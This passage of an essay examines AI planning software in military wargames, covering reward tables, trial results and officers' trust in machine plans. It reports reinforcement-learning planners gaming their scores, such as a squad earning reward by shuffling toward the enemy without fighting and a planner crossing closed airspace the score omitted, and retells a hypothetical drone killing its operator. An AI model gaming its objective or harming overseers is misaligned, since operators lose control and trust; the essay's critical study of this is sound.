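| Squad hits an obstacle | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps pass (episode ends) | 0 |

The movement entries help the software learn. An untrained squad moves at random and may wander for hours without meeting anybody, so the software would almost never discover that killing the enemy is rewarded. A small bonus for each approach gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

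Corbett trained a baseline and four variations on it. One removed "curiosity", a small extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Another changed how fast the software learns, and a third changed how many steps it considers at a time. The last removed the rewards for individual deaths on both sides but kept the 5-point rewards for whole squads and the entries for movement and obstacles.

| Variant | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode | Training time (hours) |
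|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.8 |
| No curiosity | 8.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.6 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.5 |
| No squad rewards | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

All five variants met the time limit, but four killed no enemy, and three of those four earned the highest rewards in the experiment. A staff officer who looked only at the rewards would have picked the variant with the shorter horizon, which caused no casualties.

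The examples below use arithmetic to show how this could happen. They are illustrations, not Corbett's measurements, and assume one decision per step, exactly ten soldiers on each side and the same movement bonus for short and long moves. The rows with fighting exclude any reward the squad earns by moving.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kill all ten enemies and lose nobody | 5 + 10 × 0.45 | 9.5 |
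| Kill all ten enemies and lose five soldiers | 9.5 − 5 × 0.50 | 7.0 |
| Never fight; move closer in 4,500 steps and away in 500 | 4,500 × 0.002 − 500 × 0.0008 | 8.6 |
| Never fight; move closer and away equally often | 2,500 × 0.002 − 2,500 × 0.0008 | 3.0 |
| Kill nobody and lose the whole squad | −5 − 10 × 0.50 | −10.0 |

A squad that takes many short steps forward and a few long ones back can therefore earn almost as much as a perfect victory, without any risk. Victory also ends the episode, so the squad stops collecting movement bonuses. The published results fit this explanation, since the variant without curiosity earned 8.20 with no kills and no losses, and the only positive reward in the table that doesn't require a kill is the one for moving closer.

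Corbett himself blames convergence on a local optimum, a behaviour that beats all similar behaviours but not the best one available. An untrained squad that starts a fight will probably lose soldiers and points, so the software may settle on safe movement before it has learned to fight well. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. If the problem is too little exploration, the software needs better examples or more time. If the movement bonuses are to blame, the designer should deduct as many points for a move away from the enemy as an equal move towards it gains, so that going back and forth gains nothing. Corbett's text also mentions a small penalty at every step to encourage speed, but the published table does not list it.

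The variant without squad rewards was the only one to kill any enemies, even though it earned nothing for an individual kill. It averaged 1.00 enemy kills and 0.50 friendly losses per episode, an exchange ratio of 2, but Corbett does not count any of the five variants as having succeeded in destroying the enemy squad. He gives a single figure for each variant and no range over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether removing those rewards helped or this run was lucky.

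A much better-known story about a badly written score is hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the U.S. Air Force described a simulated drone that killed its operator for repeatedly stopping it from earning points for destroying missile sites. He later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. The story illustrates how a score can go wrong, but it is not evidence of what any software has done.

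### High win rates and the risks behind them

Software can also learn to win simulated battles. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* describes Red Force Response, which Chance, Pender and colleagues built for the British defence ministry's research laboratory and presented at a NATO meeting. It plans the enemy's actions so that a friendly commander can see how a plan might be beaten before using it. In the main test, Red aircraft had to stop a stronger Blue force from capturing two bridges. The software earned 1 point for each Blue unit destroyed and 1 more for destroying all the Blue armour, minus a small penalty for the passage of time.

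After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91% of its test campaigns, compared with 27% for a human user's plan. Some of its methods look like sound tactics, although it was given no points for using them. It massed its aircraft to limit their exposure to air defences, and it held the aircraft that attack such defences at the edge of Blue's range until all of them could strike at once. Red also learned to protect a satellite ground station with its fighters, because it did better when it kept receiving the satellite's reports.

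Chance and colleagues warn that a real commander might find the software's risks unacceptable. The reward table helps to explain these risks, because it deducted no points for Red's own losses. Losing an aircraft only meant that it could no longer earn points, so w was effectively zero. This may be an advantage in a tool meant to warn Blue about dangerous enemy plans, since a real enemy might be just as careless with its pilots. An air force that used the same software to plan its own missions would want a different table.

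In another scenario, Red defended a stretch of coast against a Blue force that always followed the same plan. Movement again earned points, as did winning early. A victory halfway through the maximum length added 5,500 points under the scoring formula, while one on the last step added 100. Chance and colleagues also gave the software a curiosity reward. It won 85% of its test campaigns when they trained it on both rewards, and did worse when they trained it on either alone.

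The 27% win rate is for one predefined plan, not for a person commanding the battle as it developed, so these win rates do not measure how software compares with officers. Trials that gave officers and software the same problems, such as those of the U.S. Air Force, make a better comparison.

China has reportedly gone further in giving software the commander's role. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built a virtual commander, which held top command in large computer wargames and was used only in the laboratory. No reward table or win rate has been published, so the report is evidence of Chinese interest in the idea but not of how well the software plans.

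### Limits that the software may not break

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) tests constraints, an alternative to assigning a value to everything, on air strikes in a detailed commercial wargame, Command: Modern Operations. Before each mission, the paper's software, CONCORD, puts together one of 8,640 possible plans. Each plan specifies the routes and weapons, whether to attack the air defences first, whether to send decoys, and a condition for turning back. CONCORD can also recommend not sending the aircraft.

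The reward weights the value of the targets destroyed at 0.40 and the share of crewed aircraft that survive at 0.35, with small adjustments for exposure to air defences, lost drones, fuel and timing. At least 90% of the crewed aircraft must also survive, each survivor must land with at least 15% of its fuel, and none may enter closed airspace. The last two limits don't appear in the reward.

With six aircraft, the survival weight makes each one worth about 0.06 points, or 0.35 divided by 6. Losing an aircraft therefore doesn't lower the total score if it lets the others destroy an extra 15% of the target value. The 90% limit rules this out, because losing one aircraft in six breaks it.

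Bagci and colleagues gave each learning method 8,000 training missions in five scenarios, repeated the training three times, and tested the results on 3,000 new missions. The table compares an unconstrained learner with two constrained ones and a rule of never flying.

| Method | Average reward | Missions that broke a limit | Missions not pressed home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits in training | 0.686 | 44.2% | 0.0% |
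| Penalty for breaking limits | 0.581 | 0.4% | 26.7% |
| Only plans that pass a risk screen | 0.574 | 0.5% | 26.3% |
| Always stand down | 0.340 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The unconstrained learner earned the highest reward and broke a limit in 1,325 missions. In 1,000 of them, it sent crewed aircraft through closed airspace. In one scenario, where the closed area lay beyond a border, it did so in all 600 test missions. Routes that respected the border earned only about 0.035 less reward, but the score included no penalty for crossing it. This is the clearest experimental case in the current literature of a planner ignoring something its designers left out of the score, and real air forces observe a similar limit.

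Before each mission, the risk screen estimates how likely each plan is to break a limit. Five separate classifiers, trained on the missions flown so far, each estimate this probability, and the software may choose only among plans whose highest estimate is 5% or less. Because the classifiers can be wrong, the screen reduces violations but cannot rule them out. During training, the software may sometimes try a plan that fails the screen, but a quota on these trials keeps violations close to 5%.

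A simpler approach penalises the software for violations until their average rate is low enough. In most scenarios, this worked about as well as the screen when the software offered only its top recommendation. But when Bagci and colleagues drew alternatives from the same software, violations rose to 5.8% under the penalty method, against 0.6% under the screen. An average can also mislead a commander about the risk in a particular scenario. Two policies trained to an average limit broke it in fewer than 4% of missions overall, but in 17.0% and 19.5% of missions in a single scenario.

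Constraints brought back the problem of the planner keeping its aircraft on the ground. Standing down earns a reward of 0.34, almost all of it for aircraft that survive because they never took off. In two of the scenarios the constrained learners usually stood down, although the unconstrained learner had sometimes found plans there that destroyed the targets and broke no limit. It found them only after a phase in which about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario broke a limit. The constrained learners could not go through such a phase. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation, and under the screen each violation stops risky experiments in that scenario for about 20 missions.

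One plan that passed the screen sent the aircraft all the way in and broke no limit in 200 missions, but destroyed nothing. Bagci and colleagues conclude that a planning tool should report how often it declines to attack and how effective its attacks are, alongside its safety record. They also want it to distinguish "no acceptable plan exists" from "no plan has yet passed the test". A commander can change the mission in the first case and order more simulation in the second.

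### Learning from people's plans and comments

Long before CONCORD, designers kept software close to accepted practice by limiting the plans it could consider. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (2020) describes a tool that starts from a staff's own plan, changes it repeatedly and reruns a combat simulation to see whether each change helps. It tries only changes that make sense under doctrine. This saves computing time and rules out many absurd plans, but presumably also some unorthodox ones like those that won Eurisko its tournaments.

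Corbett proposes using the leader's plan as an example for the software to learn from. One method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second program to tell the leader's moves from the software's, and rewards the software when the second program cannot. The software learns to copy the leader without using the reward table, so it has no direct way to improve on the plan. Corbett prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic, which copies moves more strongly when they led to better results than expected. It could start from the leader's plan and then improve it.

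He has tested neither. The TigerClaw agent that began with one human demonstration suggests that a single example can help, but it still needed 112,000 battles, far more than a squad leader could run in six hours. The method Corbett prefers also keeps the reward table. If movement bonuses caused AGAMOTTO's failure, the software could start from a good attack and drift back towards walking about. Software that imitates a poor plan might also reproduce its faults.

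COA-GPT used human comments instead. In the first round of feedback, Goecks and Waytowich told it to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. In the second, they told it to send only its scout to one bridge and to split the other ground units into two groups aimed at the enemy artillery. Scores rose on average and became more consistent. But people had supplied much of the plan of attack, so the 3.4% gap reflects the joint work of humans and a language model. The researchers used the same two comments for every plan, which made the comparison consistent but doesn't show how much an ordinary officer's comments would help.

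### Enemies that respond, and what simulators leave out

A high score against an enemy with fixed tactics may mean only that the software has learned that enemy's habits. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Zhengzhou University in China tested plans against an opponent that predicts where the attacking bombers will go and moves its air defences to meet them. Their planner divides the work among several language-model agents, which propose routes, estimate losses and write timed orders. A rule checker sends faulty plans back for repair.

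This planner destroyed the enemy command centre in 61% of battles against the adaptive opponent, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro writing a plan by itself. The paper's headline figures, a 19.4% gain in success and a 41.7% cut in friendly losses, are relative changes from a different test with a weaker opponent. In that test, success rose from 72% to 86% and average friendly losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33 aircraft.

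Changing the opponent could affect the success rate more than changing the planner. In the easier setting, Gemini's plans succeeded every time against an opponent run by another language model, GLM-5, but in only 48% of battles against the adaptive opponent. A poorly trained opponent could even make a plan look better than it was. One plan succeeded in 62% of battles against an opponent that made no predictions, 90% against one with a poorly trained prediction model, and 53% against one with the best-trained model. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys may have misled the poorly trained model.

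Vidra and colleagues found a similar effect in their test bench of 50 synthetic scenarios. Blue won 92% of the battles when Red gave a single random reply to its plan, and 82% when Red picked the best of eight. Letting Red choose from 16 replies instead of eight lowered Blue's average advantage score only slightly further, from 0.485 to 0.479. They tested only simple policies that sample plans at random, and no language model, so the figures don't measure how well a real planner would do. But the results show that a win rate means little unless the designers state how thoroughly the enemy could search for a reply.

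Even the opponent in IFPV faces an attacker whose plan cannot change once the battle begins. In a war both sides would replan, set traps and learn from earlier battles. None of these experiments includes an enemy that studies and exploits the planner's objective. An enemy that knew a planner was maximising the exchange ratio could offer it easy targets to draw its forces away from the place that mattered.

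The simulated terrain is much simpler than real ground. IFPV's battlefield is two-dimensional. AGAMOTTO copies the shape of the training area and its buildings, but its soldiers cannot enter the buildings or take cover in them. The squad also moves in a fixed formation and cannot send scouts ahead or call for artillery. Casualty estimates for a village fight could be badly wrong if the simulation leaves out cover, although Corbett reasonably argues that such a simulator can still help a leader estimate how long a march will take.

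The information the software gets about the enemy varies just as much. COA-GPT received the exact position of every enemy unit, which no real staff has. In Red Force Response, units get only the information their own sensors and communications provide, and CONCORD's planner works from believed positions that can be wrong. In half the missions in one scenario, two enemy missile sites keep their radars silent until the aircraft are close. These are improvements, but designers still choose how and how often the sensors fail, and a planner can come to rely on those choices.

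Almost none of these simulators model morale. The one behind Red Force Response's 91% also leaves out experience, fatigue, health, maintenance and supplies of fuel, food and water, so its pilots never hesitate to fly into air defences and its aircraft never wait for spare parts. A real enemy company might surrender after losing a fifth of its soldiers or hold on after losing most of them. A commander cannot use a simulator that ignores this to judge which plan is more likely to end the fight early, and software trained in it cannot learn to judge that either.

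## Trials with officers who compared, used and trusted machine plans

An experienced officer can often spot a plan that would fail for a reason nobody wrote into the simulator. Since 2025 the U.S. Air Force has had battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try planning software and compare its output with their own. The U.S. Army has tried language models in its colleges and in one brigade's field training. These trials measure how quickly plans are made and how good they are, and a few also show how carefully officers check what the software gives them.

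### The Air Force's timed comparisons

The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, teams from several companies and one from the Air Force spend about two weeks writing software for part of a battle manager's job, and battle managers try it on invented problems.

In the first trial, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that decisions came seven times faster with the software, that the staff found three times as many valid solutions, and that machines and people made errors at about the same rate. Practice on the first scenario may explain some of the gain.

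In DASH 2, in July 2025, software had to choose the best available weapon for each identified target. This is a version of the weapon-target assignment problem, and a narrower job than headlines about "battle plans" suggested. Staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That works out at 400 times as many options per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, puts the speed gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The figure evidently depends on which part of the work someone times.

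Some of the options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, said the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking the right kind of sensor for the weather. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley, rates the software's accuracy as equal to that of people. It adds that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is encouraging for software written in two weeks, but it also means one fault spoiled at least a fifth of that program's recommendations, whereas human planners are less likely to all make the same mistake.

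DASH 3, held in September 2025, required fuller courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Seven software teams took part, alongside American, Canadian and British operators. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans and 48% of the human plans viable and tactically valid.

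In a May 2026 trial called MASH, the Air Force linked three programs in sequence. One recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to it, and a third built a plan around the match. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. He did not say what share of the plans were viable.

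In another DASH, in July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or quality, so DASH 3 is still the main evidence from the series on whether the software's plans are better than people's.

### How much the 97% can show

The 97% is the best score among several tools, while the 48% covers all the human plans. Picking the best tool afterwards inflates the software's score, because some tools will do well by luck. The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind each score, so this example assumes 20 per tool. If all seven tools were no better than the staff, the highest score would be about 63% on average. If all seven had an 80% chance of producing a viable plan each time, it would be about 91%. If no tool were better than the staff,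 luck would therefore be very unlikely to produce a score of 97%.

The conditions also favoured the software, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers gave the operators an hour to solve problems outside their normal training and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, covering material from the commander's intent to tables of missile performance, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The trained professionals' score of 48% probably reflects these conditions more than their everyday work.

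The winning company's result also took a lot of human work, which the time of under a minute does not include. The company had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form its software could use. In a war, intelligence reports would keep arriving in awkward formats, and somebody or something would have to clean them up before the software could plan.

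The DASH 3 simulation did not include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 was a sensor unsuited to the weather, so DASH 3 was only a limited test of whether the developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

The Air Force, which hopes to acquire software of this kind, ran the trial, scored the plans and announced the results. Neither published account says whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. In a stricter trial, outside officers would score the human and machine plans mixed together and unlabeled.

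Even a perfectly fair score would measure only whether a plan is viable, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapons can reach their targets and the timings fit together. A viable plan may still lead to defeat, or to the loss of more aircraft than the target is worth. The published results contain no exchange ratios or casualty estimates, and they don't show how the plans would do against an enemy that responded. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force intends to use the same kind of software to explore the enemy's options too. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, admitted that the service doesn't really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own side.

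DASH still showed that software can put together feasible plans far faster than people can when it has clean data, clear constraints and very little time. The best of it also made far fewer mistakes than stressed operators did on unfamiliar problems. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. These are reasons to expect delay, but they cast little doubt on the software's speed.

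### The trouble with a long list of options

Two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can check 300 options in the middle of a battle, so the software has to rank them. In DASH 2 it ranked them by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A planner with an attrition objective would rank them by predicted losses instead, and the length of the list would then create another problem.

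Suppose every option would lose ten aircraft, but the software's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of two aircraft. If a staff compares three options and picks the one with the lowest predicted losses, that prediction will average about 8.3. If the software picks the lowest of 300, the prediction will average about 4.2. The air force loses ten aircraft either way. Ranking by predicted losses pushes the plans whose losses are most underestimated towards the top, and the effect grows as more plans are compared.

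Plans differ in quality, so a list of 300 will usually contain a better one than a list of three. A commander can gain from the longer list and still suffer much heavier losses than expected. One remedy is to estimate the losses of the top few plans again, using a method that played no part in the ranking.

### A brigade that kept course of action development for people

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the U.S. Army's 101st Airborne Division spent a year building AI into its staff work but decided not to use it to develop courses of action. Each staff section had its own chatbot, trained on military doctrine, and the brigade took these chatbots to a demanding exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models "don't really understand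 three-dimensional space" and that planning an operation takes a skilled staff.

Bell was enthusiastic about other uses. Within half an hour of receiving the division's order, the brigade could send a warning order, the early notice that lets units start preparing. Its battalions were ready 72 hours ahead and had time to build obstacles and rehearse, and their defence held. AI also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources over ten days. The staff spent some of the time saved on more wargaming, so faster software led to more human checking of plans in this brigade.

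Bell's view is a commander's judgement, not based on comparing machine plans with human ones. It is also compatible with DASH, where the Air Force's developers wrote software for particular air problems and much of the relevant information was already in tables. A ground brigade needs to know which hill hides a company from which road, and a chatbot trained on doctrine has no obvious way to work that out. A language model connected to good terrain software might do better, and Bell himself thought AI could help test courses of action that people had written.

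### Wargames with a language model as referee

The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, has used language models for that kind of test. On 12 November 2025, 32 students in two groups wargamed their plans for an operation in the Indo-Pacific, and a model ruled on the result of each turn. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by the instructors and students who built the system, reports that the two groups played nine full turns in under three hours, while other teams using ordinary methods finished no more than two. Nine is the combined total, so the gain for each group may be smaller than the fivefold increase the article reports.

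The model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supply had missed. The builders also report that the groups with AI identified 40% more risks and possible changes to the plan, but they were judging their own system. Groups that play more turns also have more chances to run into problems, so the benefit may come from the extra repetitions rather than from the model's analysis.

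The model's loss estimates needed the most correction. The students lowered expectations when the model was too optimistic about attrition, and they raised the enemy's lethality after it underestimated the density of missile salvoes. They could do this because they had tables of hit probabilities to compare with its rulings. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that students and faculty had two hours of basic instruction, including how to override the model's output.

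This is some of the best evidence that officers can catch a model's mistakes, but the checks were quick. The officers held validation huddles of 60 to 90 seconds, while a typical ruling was 800 to 1,200 words long, which takes most people three to five minutes to read. The exercise also cannot show how many errors they missed, because nobody had planted a known number for them to find.

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a separate staff college experiment that ended with officers dropping an objection. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The model reduced friendly combat power to 75% of its starting level and the enemy's to 40%. If the companies began with about equal strength, the battalion would lose the equivalent of 0.75 of a company and destroy the equivalent of at least three, an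 exchange ratio of at least 4 to 1 in its favor.

The staff thought this was too good to be true and asked the model to explain. It pointed to the artillery, attack aviation and close air support behind the battalion, which the staff had assumed would have little effect. They then ran the turn again with weaker support:

| Support for the friendly battalion | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|
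| Artillery and air support both effective | 75% |
| Effective artillery, marginal air support | 70% |
| Marginal artillery, effective air support | 65% |
| Both marginal | 55% |

The article concludes that this "proved that the AI's initial logic was sound". The reruns show only that the estimate moves in a sensible direction when support weakens. A model that overstated friendly strength by 20 percentage points every time would produce the same pattern. The staff may well have been right to change their minds, since they had underrated the supporting fire, but they had compared the model's estimates only with one another. Comparing them with data from past battles or a separate combat simulation would have tested their accuracy.

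In the same experiment, long prompts that described every friendly action consistently skewed the results towards the friendly side, while shorter ones gave more realistic rulings. Both staff college wargames thus produced optimistic estimates of friendly losses. A planner with an attrition objective would depend on these estimates, and a consistent bias would make it underestimate friendly losses in nearly every attack.

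### A bad first plan at the War College

In an Army War College game on 18 July 2025, held during a course for officers who serve on theatre army staffs, a player defended a flawed plan because an AI model had approved it. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of lessons from earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked the model for a solution. Its plan looked sound, and the players noticed the flaw only after thirty minutes of play.

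The team was slow to change the plan and nearly lost the game. Wilcox and Metcalf blame both automation bias and anchoring, the tendency of a first proposal to shape later thinking even after people have reason to drop it. It is impossible to separate the two effects here because there was no second team with a human adviser for comparison. A confident colonel with a bad plan might have anchored the players just as firmly.

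In an exercise on 1 July, student strategists drew up a U.S. response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than a language model's first recommendation. The exercise compared officers directly with a model, but it covered only one class and one scenario, and nobody could establish which policy would have worked better. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator thought a serious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, but this one omission is weak support for that claim, especially since the students made it too.

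Although GPT-4o is long out of date, the players' behaviour may still be a good guide to how officers would behave today. A newer model would produce fewer bad plans, but the bad ones would probably look more convincing, and officers might take longer than thirty minutes to notice them.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Controlled experiments can separate trust in machines from the ordinary influence of advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment discussed here, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and decided whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, except in a control condition, and could change their answer.

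Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. Overall, people changed their answers 23% of the time. Harder pictures raised the rate for AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised it by 1.7.

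People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence, in which people first learn enough to trust AI and only later learn its limits.

Their data support the curve better than they support this explanation. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn also treat the 20% rate among novices as a sign of aversion to algorithms, and the lower 16% rate among experts as a sign of sound judgement. The rates can't show either without a separate count of how often each group accepted bad advice and rejected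 good advice.

They argued that the public could stand in for military personnel on such a simple task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

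| Measure | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer when adviser was thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but on either set of figures the cadets switched roughly 40% less often. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. The cadets' response to testing is more useful to an armed force than their low switching rate, because it wants officers to rely on good software and doubt poor software, and a low rate could mean that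 they ignore both.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft and so needed less help. In the earlier study, each extra correct practice picture lowered the rate of switching after AI advice by about 1.1 points. The cadets averaged about 1.25 more correct pictures out of five, which would account for only 1.4 points of the gap. Skill therefore probably explains little of the gap. However, the civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to millions of people, and that difference is much harder to adjust for.

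Conditions in both experiments differ greatly from those in a headquarters. A participant who accepts wrong advice about a picture makes one mistake, in a few seconds and with a reference guide at hand. An officer reviewing a plan has to examine dozens of connected assumptions, often without a reliable answer to compare them with. Cadets are also in their early twenties, while the people who approve a division's plans have decades more experience and many more demands on their time.

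### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys do reach more senior officers. For *Trust but verify* (Modern War Institute, 2024), Paul Lushenko of the Army War College asked service members about fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a powerful rival. He varied nine features of imaginary systems to estimate how much each one affected trust. Service members generally questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI, and their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they expected it to be, and whether regulators oversaw it.

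Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, applies a similar method to strategic decisions, with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He collected their answers in October 2023, before they had seen anything like current models. The West Point cadets were wary too, even in 2025. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, while civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points.

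Such caution may not last once people start using the software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH 3, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the AI during the trial, even though she described some of its outputs as only "about 80% solutions". An international officer at the staff college at first doubted the model's probabilistic rulings, but by the fourth turn his group was using them to refine its plans. Promoters of the software chose these stories, so they cannot show how common the change is, but they do show that an officer's survey answers may not predict how that officer behaves after a week with a tool that usually works.

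### Better plans, weaker checks

Reliable software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who checks a hundred plans and finds three bad ones gets little reward for the effort. It will be harder to keep officers looking for the software's mistakes as it improves.

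Whether this matters depends on how many plans are bad and what share of them reviewers catch. The table uses the 97% from DASH 3 and the 70% from one DASH 2 program as examples of good and mediocre software. The catch rates are invented because there are no published ones from the DASH trials.

| Case | Bad plans per 100 | Share caught | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre software, careful review | 30 | 90% | 3 |
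| Good software, careful review | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Good software, casual review | 3 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Good software that fails in new conditions, casual review | 30 | 20% | 24 |

Officers who casually review plans from good software approve slightly fewer bad ones than officers who carefully review plans from mediocre software. Automation bias is therefore a poor argument for keeping machines out of planning altogether. But it wastes most of the benefit of good software, since careful review would have cut the number of bad plans approved to 0.3 in every hundred. And if the enemy jams a sensor or changes tactics, so that the good software's plans become as unreliable as the mediocre software's, officers who have stopped checking will approve 24 bad plans in every hundred.

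Distrusting the software more also carries risks. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An officer who overrules planning software that is right 97% of the time will usually make the plan worse, unless he has information the software lacks or has found a specific fault.

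How officers check a machine plan therefore matters more than how suspicious they are of it. The staff college students had hit-probability tables, which gave them a reason to change particular loss estimates. The War College team had no such reference when it accepted its first plan. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think through a problem before consulting AI and watch models fail during training. The Air Force could measure the effect of such training in a future DASH by planting faulty plans among good ones and counting how many of the faulty ones operators approve. It would need to repeat the count after several days of reliable plans, when operators have the least reason to expect a bad one.

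## Armed forces that rewarded loss counts in Vietnam and Ukraine

In Vietnam and Ukraine, armed forces used counts of enemy losses to direct the fighting, and people did nearly all the planning. An officer whose promotion depends on a body count is in much the same position as a program rewarded for kills, since both can raise the number in ways that nobody above them wanted. But officers usually know what the count is for, and many care about that purpose.

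### The crossover point in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, hoped to destroy enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, its allies in the South, could replace them. The point at which losses overtake replacements became known as the crossover point. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, describes the two sides of the comparison: the soldiers whom North Vietnam could recruit, train and send south, and those whom the Americans could kill, capture or deter. As an equation:

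change in enemy strength = replacements − losses

The exchange ratio does not show whether the enemy's force is growing or shrinking. If the enemy loses 7,000 soldiers in a month and replaces 8,000, its force grows by 1,000, whether 700 Americans died in the fighting or 70.

Westmoreland thought a comparison of losses would favour his side. He said he faced "an enemy with relatively limited manpower", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War*. His headquarters estimated that 81,000 Communist soldiers died in 1967. Soldier of Fortune's *The U.S. Army in Vietnam* connects that estimate with his belief that the allies were slowly winning.

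Historians disagree about how much Westmoreland relied on such figures. Askonas points out that the headquarters collected more than 180 measures, including a village-by-village assessment of pacification, the effort to secure the countryside and win support for the South Vietnamese government. A historian writing for HistoryNet argues that attrition never excluded other methods and that Westmoreland chose the most logical strategy available to him. The popular picture of a general who looked only at the body count is probably unfair. The count did much more damage among the lower-ranking officers who reported it.

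### Promotion by body count

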